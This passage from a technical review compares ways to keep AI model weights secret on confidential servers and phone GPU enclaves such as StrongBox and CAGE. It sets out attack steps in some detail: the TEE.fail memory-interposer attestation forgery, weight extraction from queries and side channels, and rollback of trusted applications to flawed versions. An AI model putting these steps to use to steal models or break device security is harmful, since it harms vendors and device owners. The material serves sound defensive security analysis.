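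Encrypting the traffic between GPUs reduced its effective speed by about 10%. This affects requests with short answers more, because processing the prompt, which involves a lot of communication between GPUs, makes up a larger share of their work. For prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% when the answer had 256 tokens but only a few per cent when it had 2,048. Patching the software does not remove this loss, but using fewer GPUs reduces it.

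Loading the model is much slower too. Data reached the GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second in different tests, compared with 51.6 without protection. A server can load a model once and keep it in the GPU's memory for days, so the slower loading hardly affects its users.

### Reading a server's memory with a $1,000 device

None of these measurements test security, and in 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat the protection provided by the main processor. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and lets an attacker observe the traffic. The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked on Intel servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, which followed in October, extended the method to the newer DDR5.

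Earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (2026) describes how Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

The interposer captures only encrypted data. The researchers exploited this data without breaking the cipher, because these server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers avoided this weakness but could encrypt only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some protection in the server version to cover up to a terabyte.

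Their main target was an Intel program that vouches for a server's attestation key. Each time it signs something, it uses a fresh secret number and looks up precalculated values in a table according to that number's digits. The attack worked as follows:

1. The researchers changed the host's kernel so that the program's table would be in the memory module they were watching.
2. They cleared the processor's caches, which forced the program to fetch its data from that module, and paused the program at chosen moments.
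3. They recorded what each table entry looked like when encrypted.
4. They matched the program's later memory traffic to these entries, which revealed the secret number a few bits at a time. With a table of 16 entries, for example, each lookup would reveal four bits, so 64 lookups would reveal a 256-bit number.
5. From the secret number and the finished signature, they calculated the signing key.

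The server was up to date, and Intel's attestation service rated it as trusted. The researchers could use the server's key to sign a false attestation for any computer, including one with no enclave.

### What this did to GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues got past the checks for a confidential GPU without breaking into the GPU itself. A customer who wants a confidential GPU checks one report from the main processor and another from the GPU. The researchers forged the first with the stolen Intel key. For the second, they used a real NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer, which worked because the checks did not tie the GPU to the machine that presented the report. They demonstrated the attack on dstack, a tool for running programs in confidential virtual machines. A language model service and a programming notebook both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

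A model owner who relied on those two reports would have sent the decryption key to an ordinary computer, whose operator could then have copied the weights from memory.

The researchers also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine running on AMD's latest server processors. These processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor to prevent similar attacks by software, but the interposer bypasses this protection by reading the memory traffic directly.

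### The vendors' replies

The processor makers do not regard this as a flaw they should fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, and repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

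NVIDIA's position before the attack was less clear-cut. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against interposers on memory and on the GPU's connection among the company's goals, but excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". They explained, however, that NVIDIA relies on processor makers to protect the virtual machine's memory, and those makers do not promise to stop interposers.

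The vendors' policy is reasonable for a large cloud company that controls who enters its buildings, but much less so when the operator is the suspected attacker. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone join with their own server if its attestation is valid. Since TEE.fail, several such projects have begun to check that a server is in a known data centre, or to accept only specific processors known to be in secure places.

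### Why the design does not carry over to a phone

A phone's user is in the position of that suspected operator, with the device in hand and no guards nearby. The hardware is different too:

| NVIDIA's design assumes | On a phone |
|---|---|
| The GPU is a separate card with its own identity and firmware | The GPU is part of the main chip |
| The GPU has its own memory, which a firewall can close to the host | The GPU and main processor share the phone's memory |
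| Data crosses an external link, where encryption can protect it | Data stays in the shared memory, so there is no such link to encrypt |
| A guarded building keeps attackers away from the hardware | The likely attacker owns the hardware |

On a phone with unified memory, copying encrypted weights through a staging buffer would only move them from one part of memory to another. The GPU would still need a decrypted copy in that memory, and something other than the GPU's own firewall would have to keep Android from reading it.

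### Keeping the model off the phone

Server enclaves also offer a way around the problem, which is to leave the model in the data centre.

Like NVIDIA's GPU enclaves, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, and Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, are meant to let people use a large model without the operator being able to read their data. Both services run the companies' own models and were built on the companies' own chips. The phone handles simpler requests and sends harder ones to a server after checking an attestation of the server's software.

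Running a model on a server hides its weights from the phone's user, with or without an enclave. The enclave adds privacy for the user and, if the vendor rents its servers, protects the weights from the cloud operator. A third-party vendor can get both protections by renting confidential GPUs, without asking a phone maker for permission, but it gives up offline use and pays for the computing on every request.

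## GPU enclaves on phone chips

A phone's GPU shares memory with Android, draws the screen for every app, and depends on a large, partly closed-source driver. A GPU enclave therefore has to protect the model's weights in shared memory and return the GPU to Android quickly. It should also keep most of the driver out of the trusted computing base.

### How a GPU job can expose the weights

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *StrongBox*, describe how an Arm phone's GPU runs a job:

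1. The GPU's software reserves memory for the job's data and code, and builds a page table that tells the GPU where to find them.
2. It loads the data and code.
3. It writes a start command to the GPU's control registers.
4. The GPU reads the data and code directly from memory, does the calculation and writes back the result.
5. The GPU sends an interrupt to report that it has finished.

An attacker who controls Android's kernel can interfere with all of this. Even if Android cannot directly read the physical page that holds the decrypted weights, the attacker can add that page to another GPU job's page table and have that job copy the weights elsewhere. They can also hide a malicious job on the GPU before the secret job starts, or redirect the secret job's output to memory that Android can read.

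Moving all the GPU's software into the secure world would be difficult. Arm publishes the kernel driver for its Mali GPUs, which has about 30,000 lines of code. The larger part of the software runs in each app and is closed source. *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2021) gives its size as 48 megabytes. This part compiles code for the GPU while the app is running and relies on operating system features that the secure world lacks. Moving it would also bring its known security flaws into the secure world.

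Phones also vary more than servers. Park and Lin counted around 80 GPU models in four main families, and no model dominates the market. A method that depends on the details of one GPU may therefore cover only a small share of phones.

### Giving the GPU to the secure world

*SecDeep* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) proposes assigning the GPU to the secure world when the device starts, which prevents Android from using the GPU's control registers.

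To keep the enclave small, SecDeep divides the inference engine into two parts. Most of the engine's code uses only the size and type of the data, for example to choose the GPU's settings for a layer. This code stays in Android and works with encrypted stand-ins of the same size. The code that uses the actual values runs in the enclave. For each layer, the Android part prepares the settings, and the enclave decrypts the data and runs the layer on the GPU. The enclave also keeps a table of values it has already encrypted, because looking up a value is faster than decrypting it again.

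The researchers tested seven image models on a HiKey 960 board with a Mali-G71 GPU and 16 megabytes of secure memory. They report that SecDeep took 3 to 5 times as long as an unprotected GPU but was 16 to 172 times as fast as a processor with no acceleration. The second comparison is flattering, because the slow version did not use the processor's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once. The results for SqueezeNet, the smallest model, show how much this matters:

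| Version | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Unprotected GPU | 51 ms |
| Unprotected processor with vector instructions | 87 ms |
| SecDeep with the GPU | 240 ms |
| SecDeep on the processor with vector instructions | 287 ms |
| Unprotected processor without vector instructions | About 14,000 ms |

Using the GPU therefore saved SecDeep only about 16% of the time. Most of the delay came from encryption and from switching between worlds.

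SecDeep is also unsuitable for a vendor who wants to keep a model secret, because it is designed to keep the user's data private and assumes that the model may be public. The weights stay in ordinary memory, where SecDeep checks that nobody has changed them but does not hide them. The largest test model was 137.8 megabytes, far too big for the enclave's 16 megabytes.

Liu and colleagues put SecDeep's trusted code at 1,015 lines, which seems too low. Their breakdown lists 897 new lines in the firmware that contains the secure monitor and 1,704 in OP-TEE. The breakdown also includes no GPU driver. If Android can't use the GPU's registers, software in the secure world has to, and Deng and colleagues class SecDeep as a design that needs the driver inside the enclave. Liu and colleagues had to simulate secure access to the GPU because Mali's driver was not fully open source, so their prototype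 did not settle whether the enclave needs the driver.

### Recording jobs and replaying them

GPU replay lets an enclave use the GPU without a full driver. A developer runs the model once with the normal GPU software and records everything that passes between the main processor and the GPU, including each use of a control register, the GPU's code and commands in memory, and the interrupts. The enclave later replays the recording with new input, using a program of only about 30 kilobytes.

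Replay works for many neural networks because they perform the same operations in the same order for every input. One recording can cover the whole model, or the developer can make a separate one for each layer.

However, the recording has to come from the same GPU model. Even GPUs in the same family can differ in core count or page-table format, and either difference can break the replay. A developer would need to own every type of phone that customers might use. Recording on the customer's phone would avoid this, but Android runs the driver there and could tamper with the recording.

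Park and Lin's system, CODY, divides the recording between the phone and a trusted cloud service. The cloud runs the GPU's software but has no GPU. When the driver uses a control register, the cloud sends the request to the phone's enclave, which passes it to the real GPU and returns the response. The cloud records these exchanges and signs the recording. The recording does not need to produce a correct answer, so the enclave never has to send the cloud the model's weights or the user's data.

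The difficulty is the time the messages take. A small model that recognises handwritten digits uses the GPU's registers about 2,800 times, which took 117 seconds over a mobile connection:

117 s ÷ 2,800 ≈ 42 ms for each use

CODY reduces this delay in three ways. It groups register requests and sends them only when the driver cannot continue without a response. It also predicts the responses, since drivers repeat the same routines, and rolls back if a prediction is wrong. Finally, it copies the GPU's commands and code between the cloud and the phone but leaves out the model's data.

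On Arm hardware with Mali Bifrost GPUs, these changes reduced the recording time from several hundred seconds to 10–40 seconds. Replaying a recording was 25% faster than running the model without protection, probably because the enclave skips most of the driver's work.

This is the best speed result of any design here, but it depends on the model behaving predictably. A new model needs a new recording on each type of GPU. Language models could be harder to support because prompt length changes the size of the calculations. A vendor might have to record several lengths and pad each prompt to fit one.

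### Guarding the GPU during a secret job

StrongBox leaves the whole GPU driver in Android and takes control only while the GPU is working on a secret job. Its code runs in the secure monitor. It uses stage-2 page tables to stop Android from accessing individual pages, and the TrustZone memory controller to block other devices. The controller alone would not be enough, because it supports only a few regions and a GPU's buffers are scattered through memory.

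A secret job runs as follows:

1. Android's driver reserves memory for the job in a fixed region, builds the GPU's page table, and loads the code and the encrypted data.
2. The driver holds back other jobs until the GPU is idle, then calls the monitor.
3. The monitor removes the GPU's control registers from Android's stage-2 table and redirects the GPU's interrupt to itself.
4. It checks that no other job is hidden on the GPU and that the GPU's page table does not lead to memory outside the protected region.
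5. It locks the job's memory, verifies the code and decrypts the data.
6. It starts the job and returns the processor core to Android while the GPU works.
7. When the interrupt arrives, the monitor encrypts or erases the data and gives the GPU back to Android.

If page 700 is part of the job's data, access to it changes like this:

| Moment | Contents of page 700 | Android | GPU | Other devices |
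|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the job | Encrypted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| During the job | Decrypted | No | Yes | No |
| Between two secret jobs that both use the page | Decrypted | No | No | No |
| After the last job | Encrypted or erased | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Keeping the page decrypted between jobs makes StrongBox much faster. One benchmark, which solves a large set of equations, runs 4,094 separate GPU jobs. It took 49 seconds without protection and 52 seconds with StrongBox. When StrongBox encrypted and decrypted everything for each job, the benchmark took almost 37 minutes.

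The StrongBox prototype ran on a Juno R2, an Arm development board with a Mali-T624 GPU and 8 gigabytes of memory. It increased the running time of six general computing benchmarks by between 4.70% and 15.26%. The researchers counted 1,366 lines of trusted code.

They also ran three image models:

| Model | Weights | Unprotected | StrongBox | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.2 MB | 333 ms | 342 ms | 2.80% |
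| SqueezeNet | 4.62 MB | 784 ms | 851 ms | 8.48% |
| MobileNet-v1 | 16.23 MB | 889 ms | 1,064 ms | 19.67% |

In these tests, StrongBox encrypted the models' inputs and outputs but only checked the weights for changes, as SecDeep does. The design can encrypt weights too, but the researchers did not measure the overhead. Even the check was slow for larger models. Protecting and checking MobileNet's weights took 101 milliseconds, or about 6 milliseconds per megabyte. At that rate, a 1-gigabyte language model would need about 6 seconds before it could start. A newer chip would be faster, but the models run on phones have also grown.

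### Objections to StrongBox

*TZ-LLM* criticises StrongBox for reserving a fixed amount of memory. StrongBox's prototype set aside 264 megabytes, which was ample for MobileNet but is about a quarter of what the smallest language model in TZ-LLM's tests needs.

Another objection is that data has to be encrypted whenever it moves between protected and ordinary memory. StrongBox avoids most of this encryption within a single program, as the equation benchmark shows. But it erases or encrypts the data when the program ends, so the next program has to decrypt its weights again. Keeping the first program open would avoid this, but no other secret program could start until it finished.

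*TZ-LLM* also points out that the inference engine remains unprotected in Android. This is only partly a weakness, because StrongBox checks each GPU job's code and its place in the sequence, so an altered engine could not simply submit a job that copies out the weights. The objection matters more for work the engine does on the main processor, which StrongBox does not cover. Language models often do some of their work there, such as choosing the next token.

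A more serious problem today is that the prototype does not work on devices with a hypervisor. Deng and colleagues considered this acceptable in 2022 because most phones did not use one. Newer Android phones do, and pKVM needs the stage-2 tables that StrongBox uses for its own protection. StrongBox would have to become part of the hypervisor or hide individual pages another way.

### Extending realms to the GPU

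Realms avoid this conflict because the chip itself hides their memory from Android. But a realm can't safely use a phone's GPU without further changes, because the basic design treats the GPU as untrusted.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CAGE*, solve this with pairs of jobs. Android's driver prepares a stub job that has the right structure but no secret data. The secure monitor then replaces it with the real job. Suppose the driver has assigned an empty buffer at page 300, while the real weights are in the realm at page 700:

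1. The developer sends the weights to the realm over an encrypted connection. Android's driver receives only the GPU code and a description of the buffers, such as their sizes.
2. The driver builds the stub job and puts it in the queue. When its turn comes, the driver waits for the GPU to become idle and calls the monitor.
3. The monitor checks the buffer descriptions against a signature stored in the realm. It builds a new GPU page table that leads to page 700 instead of page 300.
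4. It blocks Android and other devices from the GPU's control registers and from the job's code and settings.
5. It gives the GPU its own ownership table, which lets it reach this realm's memory but not any other realm's.
6. It verifies the code, checks that no other job is hidden on the GPU and starts the real job.
7. Afterwards, it clears the GPU's caches and returns the GPU to Android. The result stays in the realm.

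Android sees the GPU code and the buffer sizes, which may reveal the model's structure. It does not see the weights.

CAGE addresses several objections to StrongBox. Data can stay decrypted inside the realm, so the monitor does not have to encrypt it for each program. The memory is not limited to a small fixed region, and the model's owner no longer has to trust the secure world's operating system and applications.

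The evidence for CAGE's speed is weaker, because no chip with realms was available. The researchers tested CAGE's functions in Arm's simulator, using a test device that accesses memory as a GPU would. They measured speed on the same kind of Juno board as StrongBox, replacing the missing instructions with older ones that they expected to take about as long. On the same six benchmarks, CAGE increased running time by 0.58% to 5.31%, with an average of 2.45%. Part of its advantage over StrongBox comes from starting the timing after the realm had received and decrypted the data.

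CAGE adds only 1,301 lines of code to the secure monitor, but this code has to process GPU jobs from untrusted programs, and a mistake in the monitor could endanger the whole phone. Wang and colleagues estimate that the existing monitor has about 400,000 lines.

ACAI, a system by Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues (2024), lets realms use GPUs and other accelerators directly. Each realm then needs its own GPU driver, which Wang and colleagues criticise because it gives an attacker more code to exploit. For the phone maker, the driver may be safer inside a realm, since a flaw in it should expose only that realm instead of every secret on the phone. ACAI still adds about 1,600 lines of code to the monitor and 400 to the Realm Management Monitor, whereas ASGARD leaves the monitor unchanged.

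### Sharing the GPU with the screen

A phone can't give up its GPU for days, as a server can to one customer, because it needs the GPU to draw its screen properly. *TZ-LLM* makes this kind of objection to SecDeep, which never returns the accelerator to Android.

Replay, StrongBox and CAGE temporarily take over the GPU. With CODY, the enclave also needs sole use of the GPU during recording, so a new model could disrupt the display for 10 to 40 seconds the first time it runs. Replaying the recording takes much less time.

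StrongBox and CAGE cannot interrupt a secret job once it has started. The resulting delay depends on how the developer divides the work. The equation benchmark's 4,094 jobs used the GPU for 47.3 seconds:

47.3 s ÷ 4,094 ≈ 11.6 ms per job

When a screen updates 60 times a second, the GPU has 16.7 milliseconds to draw each image, so short jobs like these might cause only slight stuttering. But another benchmark ran as a single 13.5-second job, during which the GPU could not draw anything. Deng and colleagues suggest letting the main processor draw the screen temporarily, and argue that typical secret jobs, such as face recognition, take less than a second. A language model can spend much longer generating text, although its work divides naturally into short jobs.

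When two secret programs compete for the GPU, StrongBox makes the second wait until the first has finished all its jobs. CAGE can switch between programs after each job, which would suit a phone with several protected models better.

Deng and colleagues measured StrongBox's effect on ordinary programs. Tests of the main processor ran 1.91% slower beside a secret GPU program and 1.28% slower beside an ordinary one, so StrongBox leaves the processor largely free. They did not measure the effect on the display, so there is little evidence of how smoothly a phone would scroll.

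Wang, Wang and Zhang (2023) worked on the opposite problem, in which ordinary jobs delay an urgent secret one. Their system, AvaGPU, gives a secret GPU job priority while the secure program that needs it is running. This would help a device that must respond on time, but on a phone it could delay the display.

An NPU does not draw the screen, so sharing one between the two worlds, as TZ-LLM does, avoids this conflict.

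### Firmware and chip makers' plans

StrongBox and CAGE both trust the GPU and its firmware. This is a large assumption if the GPU contains a small processor whose software could read the memory that holds the model. A 2025 attack called Mole used such a processor to break GPU enclaves. *FAARM* (2025) proposes a way to authenticate and attest the firmware of Mali GPUs, so that an enclave could refuse to use a GPU with altered firmware.

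Like ASGARD and TZ-LLM, sNPU (2024) is an enclave design for NPUs. It is for NPUs that are part of the main chip, as they are on phones.

RME Device Assignment is Arm's own plan for adding accelerators to realms. It would add a table of device permissions to the SMMU and use a standard protocol for devices to prove their identity to a realm. Wang and colleagues described it in 2024 as a high-level concept without finished hardware. Arm's plan matters more than a research prototype because phone chip makers build on Arm's designs, but they would still have to choose to include it. It is unclear whether any has committed to doing so for a phone.

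### Who may load a model

Model vendors can benefit from a faster enclave only if they can put their models in it. The designs differ in whether they allow this, partly because most of their creators were trying to protect users' data and did not consider the user likely to steal the model.

| Design | Does it hide the weights? | What does a new model need? | What does an outside developer need? |
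|---|---|---|---|
| SecDeep | No | A supported format and a hash of the model | Access to the secure world |
| GPU replay with CODY | Yes | A recording for each type of GPU | Access to the secure world |
| StrongBox | It can, but the tests did not | Small changes to the program and a list of when it uses each buffer | No further approval once the phone has StrongBox |
| CAGE | Yes | Signatures for the GPU code and buffer descriptions | Permission to use a realm |

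SecDeep and CODY are still subject to the usual TrustZone restrictions, because part of the protected program runs in the secure world. With CODY, a phone maker could perhaps install one replay program and let developers supply recordings and encrypted weights as data. But a recording contains GPU code, and the GPU can access secure memory while running it, so the phone maker would need to stop one developer's recording from reading another developer's secrets.

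StrongBox comes closest to open access. Deng and colleagues write that "anyone can pass code/data to StrongBox and use the GPU TEE", and developers need no signature from the phone maker. The phone maker installs a key pair and a certificate for the public key. A developer creates an encryption key, encrypts it with the phone's public key and sends the result to StrongBox, which recovers the developer's key and uses it to decrypt their code and data. StrongBox's checks are meant to confine each job to its own memory, so even a malicious developer should not be able to reach the phone's other secrets.

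However, StrongBox as described would not keep a model secret from the phone's user, because it uses one key for everything in a program. A single key is enough when the user owns all the data, but an app that sends a photograph to a protected model would need the key to encrypt the photograph and read the encrypted answer. An attacker could take the key from the app's memory and decrypt the weights. A model vendor would need separate keys for the weights and for the app's inputs and outputs. This change seems manageable, but Deng and colleagues did not build or test it.

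CAGE's researchers expect third-party developers to request realms and send data to them directly. This suits model vendors better because they can send the weights straight to the realm without giving the app the key. CAGE can also work with Shelter, which creates enclaves for individual apps instead of whole virtual machines. *Complementing Confidential Computing Environment for Applications on Arm CCA* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents this kind of enclave partly as a response to third-party developers' limited access to TrustZone.

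With StrongBox or CAGE, as with SANCTUARY, the phone maker could therefore make a single decision instead of approving each developer. But it would have to change the secure monitor and the GPU driver, maintain both changes through later updates, and accept GPU code from companies it has never examined. CAGE also requires a chip with realms, and Android must let ordinary apps create them.

A phone maker could also install the same technology but reserve it for its own assistant. The assistant would run quickly and its weights would stay secret, while other companies' models would remain in ordinary memory.

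## Attacks that isolation does not stop

A working enclave stops Android from reading a model's weights. But an attacker who owns the phone can still query the model, measure the phone while the model runs, look for a flaw in the secure world's software, or attack the hardware that holds the weights.

### Learning the weights from the answers

A model's answers depend on its weights, so they reveal something about them. With a very small model, a thief can calculate the weights exactly. Take a logistic model that receives two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and returns the probability *p* that a payment is fraudulent. It has two weights and a bias *b*, which is a constant added to the sum:

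*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

Rearranging this gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

The thief chooses the inputs and sees *p*, so each answer provides a linear equation with three unknowns. Three answers are enough, provided the three inputs do not lie on a straight line:

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | What the thief learns |
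|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | *w*₁ + *b* = 2.5, so *w*₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | *w*₂ + *b* = −0.5, so *w*₂ = −1 |

Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places would hardly help. The thief would still get about 1.95, −0.98 and 0.49.

This method doesn't extend easily to a neural network, which passes its sums through non-linear functions in layer after layer. According to *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025), an early extraction method needs around 100 queries for each weight or bias, even for fairly simple networks. At that rate, a model with 1 billion weights would need 100 billion queries, which would take more than 300 years at ten queries a second.

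Most thieves would therefore settle for an approximation. They send the model many inputs, record its answers and train their own model to reproduce them. The copy has different weights but may do the same job. When Nayan and colleagues repeated the published tests of ML-Doctor, a tool for this attack, they got accuracies of 92% to 94%. Those tests assumed that the thief had data similar to the original training data. They also found eight models from real apps in the right format, but ML-Doctor could not load any of them, so these accuracies are weak evidence of how well the attack works on apps in use.

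### Returning less information

A vendor can make copying harder by returning only a label, such as "fraud" or "not fraud". Each answer from the logistic model then shows only whether *z* is positive or negative. The thief can still search for points where the label changes, such as *x*₁ = −0.25 when *x*₂ is 0, and *x*₂ = 0.5 when *x*₁ is 0. These two points fix the boundary between the labels, which is all the thief needs to reproduce every decision. Each query halves the range left to search, so about 20 queries would locate each point to one part in a million. Hiding the probabilities therefore raises the number of queries from 3 to about 40.

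Returning only labels protects larger models better. In tests of split models by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker copied an image classifier that ran entirely in an enclave and returned only labels, and the copy classified 15.4% of images correctly. But the attacker made very few queries, and one who made more would probably do better. A chatbot can't use this defence because it has to return text.

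Some defences alter the model's answers instead. According to Nayan and colleagues, one method gives misleading answers to inputs that look unlike the model's normal data, and reduced a copied model's accuracy to 14.3%. A thief can try to avoid this defence by sending ordinary public images, and a genuine customer who sends an unusual photograph may get a wrong answer.

Limiting the number of queries is harder on a phone than on a server. A thief who controls Android can remove any limit in the app, so the enclave has to count the queries and store the total where Android can't reset it, such as in a replay-protected memory block. The thief can also get around a per-phone limit by buying more phones. A vendor could make the model's licence expire after a certain number of queries and renew it online, though this would restrict offline use. Nayan and colleagues suggest that an attack with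 10,000 queries would increase a device's power consumption enough to be noticed. That might protect someone else's phone, but it wouldn't deter a thief using their own.

### Timing and caches

A side channel is an effect of a computation, such as its duration or power use, that reveals something about the data involved. Some side channels reveal a model's structure, some the user's data, and a few the model's weights. The structure is often the least valuable of the three because many vendors start from a public design.

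The processor's caches are one source of leaks. TrustZone labels each cached copy with its world, so Android can't read the secure world's copies, but the two worlds still share the same cache space. In a method called Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of a cache with their own data, waits for the model to run, and then times a second read of the data. A slow read means the model has pushed the attacker's data out, which shows roughly which memory addresses the model used.

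Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SLAC*, showed that an ordinary program on the main processor of Apple's M1, a chip for Macs and iPads, could observe a language model running on the GPU through the cache they share. The program recovered keywords from the input with up to 94.8% accuracy and the model's responses with up to 88.9%, but it did not recover any weights. Phone chips with a similar shared cache may have the same weakness.

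Spielman and colleagues did recover weights, from a small model in an Intel SGX enclave. They exploited the exponential function, which many models use between layers. Common versions of this function run different instructions depending on the size of the number they receive. In simplified form, the attack on a neuron that calculates *z* = *wx* + *b* works as follows:

1. The attacker changes the input *x* gradually and watches which pages of memory the enclave uses.
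2. The pattern changes when *z* passes a known threshold. Suppose this happens at *x* = 0.25 for a threshold of 1, and at *x* = 1.25 for a threshold of 3.
3. The attacker now has two equations, 0.25*w* + *b* = 1 and 1.25*w* + *b* = 3, so *w* = 2 and *b* = 0.5.

The attack does not need probabilities from the model. It recovered every weight and bias in the first layer of an 11-input network with an average error below 1%, using about 20 runs per weight. It only partly recovered later layers.

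An attacker could not simply repeat this on a phone, because SGX leaves the enclave's page tables under the main operating system's control, whereas a TrustZone secure world has its own. But the weakness is in the machine learning software, and the researchers found similar functions in many popular libraries. The best remedy is to write functions that follow the same steps whatever the data, as good cryptographic libraries do, but few inference engines have been checked for this.

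### Power and electromagnetic emission

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emission vary slightly with the numbers it handles. As a rough model, suppose the emission grows with the number of ones in a result's binary form. An attacker who wants to know whether a weight is 2 or 3 can send the inputs 1, 3 and 5 and compare the predictions:

| Guess | Results of the multiplication | Number of ones in each result |
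|---|---|---|
| Weight is 2 | 2, 6, 10 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Weight is 3 | 3, 9, 15 | 2, 2, 4 |

If the signal is about equal for the first two inputs and twice as strong for the third, the weight is probably 3. Real measurements are very noisy, so the attacker records the signal many times and picks the guess that correlates best with the recordings.

*SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this research and found a large gap between recovering some weights and copying a model. Attackers needed to know the model's structure and inputs. The review's general threat model also assumes that they have an identical device to practise on and that the target has no countermeasures. Most studies recovered weights only from the first layer, and many tried to recover just nine weights.

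Small errors also build up from layer to layer. In the review's simulations, a stolen copy of the image model MobileNet needed weights 99.94% accurate to classify about 78% of images correctly. The best attacks at the time achieved 99.75%. Other models tolerated larger errors, so the simulations do not rule out copying those models this way.

GPUs are difficult targets because they do many calculations at once. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, nevertheless extracted weights from image models on two of NVIDIA's small Jetson boards. They placed a probe close to the chip, which on a product would mean opening the case. Measurements took ten days on the older board (about 15 million recordings, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, 2026) and a day on the newer one. After another day or two of processing, a computer could extract one weight every five or six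 minutes.

This attack is practical for a small model but not for a large one. At five minutes per weight, the 49-kilobyte speech model in Offline Model Guard would take about 170 days on one computer, assuming one byte per weight. A language model with 1.1 billion weights would take more than 10,000 years. The work divides easily between computers, but the language model would still take 10,000 of them about a year.

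The measurements are becoming faster. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) modelled how a GPU's threads work together to recover all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network from at most a few hundred thousand recordings. They chose inputs so that only one unknown weight affected each result. This doesn't work on a language model, because the model converts words into fixed lists of numbers that the attacker can't choose freely.

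The same researchers picked up weight-related signals from a desktop GPU running a language model, from a metre away and through glass. They assumed they already knew seven weights and tried to find the eighth. After 2 million recordings, the right value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates in three tests. They describe this as a proof of concept that is not yet practical. They also point out that if a vendor has fine-tuned a public model with LoRA, a thief needs only the small set of extra weights.

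The following table shows what recent work has recovered. None of these studies extracted a model from a phone.

| Work | Device | What leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Apple M1 | Language model inputs and outputs |
| Spielman and colleagues | Intel SGX enclave | First-layer weights of a small network; some later ones |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson boards | Weights of image models |
| *Kraken* | Jetson board | All first-layer weights of a small network |

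Two papers from October 2026 show the same contrast between weights and user data. *Guess My Weight* covers exact recovery of a single 32-bit weight, the first in a network, while *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* targets whole prompts and answers. Long-range attacks have focused on model architecture. For example, AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed* describes research that used a GPU's emissions to identify a model's architecture from a distance.

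A thief might measure the enclave's cryptography rather than target the weights directly, because a model may have billions of weights while the key that decrypts it typically has only 128 or 256 bits. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) examines attacks of this kind on the signing keys of modern smartphones. A thief who obtained an enclave's attestation key could imitate the enclave and request the model from the vendor, as the TEE.fail researchers did with a server. However, keys are a more familiar target than weights, and cryptographic software often includes countermeasures that inference engines lack.

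Similar countermeasures exist for models. An enclave can shuffle the order of its calculations or mask the numbers with random values, though this slows the calculations or takes up more chip area. Metal shielding protects against distant antennas but does little against an owner who can open the phone.

### Flaws in secure-world software

A software flaw can give a thief the whole model at once, whereas side channels extract it slowly. In *SoK: Understanding the Prevailing Security Vulnerabilities in TrustZone-assisted TEE Systems* (2020), Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues examined 207 bug reports about secure-world software from several major suppliers. They found many ordinary programming errors, and some systems lacked protections long standard elsewhere, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable addresses.

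Busch, Mao and Payer described a more recent example in *GlobalConfusion* (2024). In GlobalPlatform's programming interface, an app can send a trusted application either a plain number or a reference to a block of memory. The trusted application should check which it has received, but the interface did not force it to. If the developer forgot the check, an attacker could send a number of their choice where the program expected a memory address, and the program would read or write at that address. The researchers scanned 14,777 trusted applications from real devices and found 14 previously unknown critical flaws, as well as 19 that suppliers already knew about or had quietly fixed.

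A flaw in the application that runs the model could expose the weights directly. A thief who exploits a flaw in a different application would usually need a second flaw to take over the secure operating system. Protected virtual machines share this risk, but realms would avoid it.

### Bringing back old trusted applications

Fixing a flaw is not enough if the phone still accepts the old program. The manufacturer's signature on an old trusted application remains valid, so an attacker can proceed like this:

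1. Find an old firmware update that contains a trusted application with a known flaw.
2. Copy that version into Android's storage in place of the new one.
3. Ask the secure operating system to load it. The signature check succeeds.
4. Exploit the flaw.

In 2022, the security company Check Point reported that it could overwrite new trusted applications with old ones on Xiaomi phones with MediaTek chips, because the phones did not check the applications' versions. An attacker could use this to undo Xiaomi's security fixes.

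In *Spill the TeA* (2024), Busch, Mao and Payer measured how often five major phone makers failed to block versions of trusted applications with known vulnerabilities. They collected 35,541 trusted applications from 1,330 firmware images and used 37 known vulnerabilities to test whether the affected versions were blocked. Protection was often missing or ineffective. The team then exploited two different secure-world systems on fully updated phones.

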